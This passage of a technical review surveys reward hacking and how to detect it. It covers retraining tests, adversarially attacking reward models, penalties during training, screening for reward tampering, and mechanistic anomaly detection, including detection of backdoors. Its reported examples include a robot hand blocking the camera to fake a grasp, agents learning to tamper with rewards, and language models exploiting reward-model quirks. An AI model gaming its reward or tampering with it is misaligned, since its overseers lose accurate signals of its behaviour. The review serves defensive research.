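McKinney and colleagues studied the problem in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They trained a policy and a reward model together on 2,000 comparisons, froze the reward model, and trained new policies on it from random starting weights. They varied how many steps the original policy trained for while the comparisons were being collected, from 1 million to 8 million, but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and five new policies per reward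 model.

With more steps, the original policies got better and the new policies got worse. In the 8-million-step example, almost all the compared clips showed good running, while in the 1-million-step example they covered bad, mediocre and good running. A new policy starts out running badly, so it needs a reward model that can tell bad running from slightly less bad running. McKinney and colleagues suggest that this explains why the new policies got worse, but they did not test it separately. If they are right, a test on the original policy's states would not reveal the problem, because the reward model has plenty of labels for those states.

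The second experiment used a 20 × 20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a small gap. The agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the reward model learned little about the outer room and predicted high rewards for some of its cells. Across 20 seeds, some new policies did much better than the originals, but nearly as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. When the reward was the mean of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The ensemble made almost no difference to the original policies, so a test on those alone would have missed its benefit.

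The ensemble helped by averaging predictions, not by detecting errors. Suppose the outer room has 200 cells, and a single model's predictions there are independent and random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. On average, the highest will be about 13.7, above the grid's true maximum of 10. Averaging five independent models reduces the standard deviation to 2.2 and the highest prediction to about 6.1, too low to attract the agent. Averaging would help much less if the models shared their errors.

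McKinney and colleagues are cautious about how far these results extend. The true reward in HalfCheetah is very simple, and they don't know whether the same mechanism caused the Atari failures. In a smaller grid with a single goal, more training of the original policy did not make new policies worse, although the learned reward moved further from the true one, as measured by EPIC. They think remedies that work in small experiments may not work in large ones.

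### Retraining from scratch as a standard test

McKinney and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely test learned rewards by training new policies on them. To include a detector in this test, the designer should freeze both the detector and the reward model, train several new policies from different seeds, and measure their true returns. Someone who needs only the original policy can discard the reward model and skip the test, but it matters to anyone who plans to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a larger network.

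Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) ran this test on their own method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They start with a flawed hand-written reward and learn a correction to add to it. In each round, a simulated rater compares episodes from the current policy with episodes from a fixed reference policy. If the hand-written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the correction could raise the better episode's reward or lower the worse one's. The training loss favours lowering the worse one's, which suits delusions because they are overestimates.

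New policies trained on the repaired rewards were close to optimal in simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose control, averaged over three seeds. But in the glucose task, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than it had during the repair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. A retraining test should last at least as long as the longest run the designer plans, because a reward that works in a short run may fail in a longer one.

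The quality of the reference policy hardly mattered, and one with random weights did about as well as a sensible one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this is because the reference only has to visit different states from the current policy. This fits McKinney's explanation for HalfCheetah, where the labels covered too little bad behaviour.

### Searching for weak spots before the policy does

A designer can also look for exploits deliberately and add them to the training data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate language model to find responses that one reward model likes and another dislikes. For a response y, the attacking model maximises

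R₁(y) − λR₂(y), provided that R₁(y) > T

R₁ is the reward model under attack, R₂ is a second reward model, and T is the average reward of the initial policy's responses to the same prompt. The weight λ is between 8 and 12. Maximising R₁ − R₂ would also find responses that both models score well, but by different amounts. With λ = 10, a response with R₁ = 3 and R₂ = 1 gets −7, and one with R₁ = 1 and R₂ = −1 gets 11, although R₁ − R₂ is 2 for both.

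The method, Adv-RM, keeps the responses with unusually high disagreement and pairs each with an above-average ordinary response, which it labels as better. It adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three of the strongest public reward models of the time. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the attacking response and a judge preferred the alternative. With humans as judges, attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Skywork 27B, 83% against Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% against Nemotron 340B. The rate was about 20% for policies that had only been trained for too long. Skywork gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron 340B to text with no punctuation.

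These results also show that a detector's value depends heavily on the test data. On ordinary responses, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05, so disagreement would have looked useless in a static test. On the attacking responses, it was −0.70. The attack kept R₁ high, so a large disagreement there mostly meant that R₂ was low, and the correlation largely shows that R₂ still gave bad responses low scores. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a bad response if every reward model overrates it.

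Policies trained on the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary ones. In the synthetic experiment, their best performance was only slightly better, so the main benefit was stability. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Using many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the pairs were too alike. Some pairs may also be mislabeled, because nobody checks them. If the attacks used for training succeed about as often as those on the two Nemotron models, human judges would disagree with the label on roughly one pair in five.

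*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that policies trained on adversarially trained reward models drifted less from their starting point, and that a language-model judge preferred their responses. But the reward model with the most adversarial training predicted held-out data worse than the one with none, and policies trained on it were not significantly better than those trained on a reward model with less adversarial training.

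### Updating the guard as the policy moves

No search before training finds every error, so the designer may want to update the detector or the reward while the policy trains. Recalibrating the detector on the policy's latest states can make it classify a delusion as normal, so the safer methods bring in new information.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes Dynalize, which looks for suspicious patterns in a language model's responses during training and adds a penalty for each. In clinical counselling and creative writing, the penalties kept training useful for longer and improved the final responses. Without them, the patterns spread to most responses, and even to the model's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. Dynalize can penalize a pattern only after it has appeared in the responses.

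The Dynalize study also retrained the reward model on the patterns it had discovered, but this did not prevent reward hacking. Adv-RM also relies on retraining, so it may have the same problem, although the two methods find their examples differently. The retrained model scored 78.61% on the standard test set and the original scored 78.48%, so accuracy on that set did not show whether the retraining had worked.

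A stricter approach checks each experience before the policy learns from it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) studies agents that receive a reward from the environment but can tamper with it. The method uses a reward model and a value predictor, both first trained on experience without tampering, to decide whether the agent may learn from each suspicious new transition.

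1. Copy the agent twice and train both copies for l updates, one with the new transition in its data and one without.
2. Run both resulting policies in a simulation and score them with the current reward model and value predictor.
3. Keep the transition if including it did not lower the score. Otherwise discard it and restart the episode.

The method tests where a piece of experience would lead the policy rather than whether it looks unusual. In four grid tasks and three simulated robot tasks, agents trained with it did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while standard agents learned to tamper.

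The checks take a lot of computation. Checking one transition requires 2l updates and 2kn simulated steps, where k is the number of test episodes per policy and n is their length. With l = 100, k = 10 and n = 50, that is 200 updates and 1,000 simulated steps. To reduce the computation, the method checks only transitions whose observed reward differs noticeably from the model's prediction. The team also used the true dynamics for most of the simulated steps. In a task where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, they supplied a simulation without that illusion.

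Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the scores are within ε of the true returns, accepting a transition lowers the true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so small losses could add up over thousands of decisions. It also depends on the reward model staying accurate for the policies that training produces, and that accuracy is in doubt when the agent exploits the reward model.

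### Asking why a reward is high

Detectors usually test whether an input is unusual. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead tests whether a network produced its output in an unusual way. *Heuristic Arguments* (Neyman, 2023), a talk on work at the Alignment Research Center, begins with a robot hand that learned to block the camera so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. The reward was high, but for a different reason than in a genuine grasp.

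The simplest approach is to look for outliers in the network's activations, for example with Mahalanobis distance. Neyman objects that this treats all directions in activation space as equally important, although some affect behaviour much more than others, and that it may miss anomalies that are not a linear function of the activations.

The Mahalanobis distance can be the same for an anomalous input as for trusted ones. Suppose three activations are always +1 or −1, and their product is +1 on every trusted input. Four combinations satisfy this, and if they are equally common, each activation has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and no two are correlated. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then 3 for every trusted input. It is also 3 when all three activations are −1, a combination that never occurs on trusted inputs. Checking the product would reveal this anomaly, because the product is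 −1.

Neyman proposes finding features, such as that product, that explain why the AI earns a high reward on trusted inputs. The designer then uses only those features to predict the reward on a new input. If the actual reward is high but the features don't predict it, the AI must have earned it in some other way, so the designer flags the input. Neyman presents this as a research plan with many open problems.

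Tests of simpler versions have given mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. Detectors then had to identify uses of the faulty rule, given only activations from easy, correctly answered questions and unlabelled test data. The best detector averaged an AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B, and no detector worked on every model and task. Using a wider range of names usually made detection harder, which suggests that some of the earlier success came from recognising the names.

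These detectors also flagged the faulty rule when it gave the right answer. On Llama, the AUROC was 0.806 in those cases and 0.766 when the rule gave a wrong answer. A detector of unusual mechanisms can therefore raise false alarms on accurate predictions, as a novelty detector can.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, detect anomalies without using activations, which an adversary can disguise. They make many small random changes to the network's weights and record how its loss changes on a new input and on trusted ones. If the losses rise and fall together, the network probably handles the inputs in the same way. The method's AUROC was at least 0.98 on language models with backdoors, which are hidden, planted behaviours that a trigger activates. They have only preliminary evidence on other unfamiliar inputs and did not test reward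 models.

All these methods can find a reward that is high for an unusual reason, but not one that is high for the usual reason when that reason is wrong. Robometer's scores for the wrong drawer are probably an example of the second kind. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to episodes in which the robot opened the middle one. The scores apparently depended on a drawer opening, regardless of which one, and the same feature would raise the scores of genuine successes. To find such an error, a person has to ask what the usual reason is, as Michaud and colleagues did with their invented inputs.

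### Warning signs

The most familiar sign of trouble is that the predicted reward keeps rising while a separate measure of success levels off or falls. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this pattern in a small language model trained against a biased reward, starting at widely different steps in different runs. The choice of measure matters because the affected models lost ability on the kind of task they had trained for, but some lost very little on Arena-Hard, a general test of chat ability.

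Other failures have different signs.

| Failure | What a practitioner would notice |
|---|---|
| The policy has found delusions that the detector misses | The guarded reward rises and flags become rarer, but an independent measure of success does not improve |
| The reward model relies on the wrong feature | The score changes when an irrelevant detail changes, or stays the same when the instruction changes |
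| One kind of failure looks like progress | The success rate and the rate of that failure rise together, and that failure had an above-average score before training |
| The labels cover too little behaviour | New policies do worse than the original or vary widely between seeds, and most labelled clips show good behaviour |
| The reward holds up only for a limited amount of training | The true return falls when a run lasts longer than the runs used to learn the reward |
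| All the reward models share an error | They agree with each other, but a judge trained on different data gives lower scores, or the outputs drift towards one style |
| Retraining has not removed an exploit | The behaviour returns in the next policy, although test accuracy is as good as before |

Most of these signs require a measurement that does not come from the reward model or its training data. Automatic judges are convenient, but they can be fooled too. Human judges confirmed that 83% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B were successful, while a 405-billion-parameter language model confirmed only 24%.

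A small amount of human checking can be enough if the failure is common. In *CriticHack*, wrong-drawer failures rose from 14.1% to 25.0% of episodes. With 100 labelled episodes from before training and 100 from after, the standard error of that difference is about 5.6 percentage points, so a rise of this size would be barely detectable. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take more than 2,000 labelled episodes from before training and as many from after.
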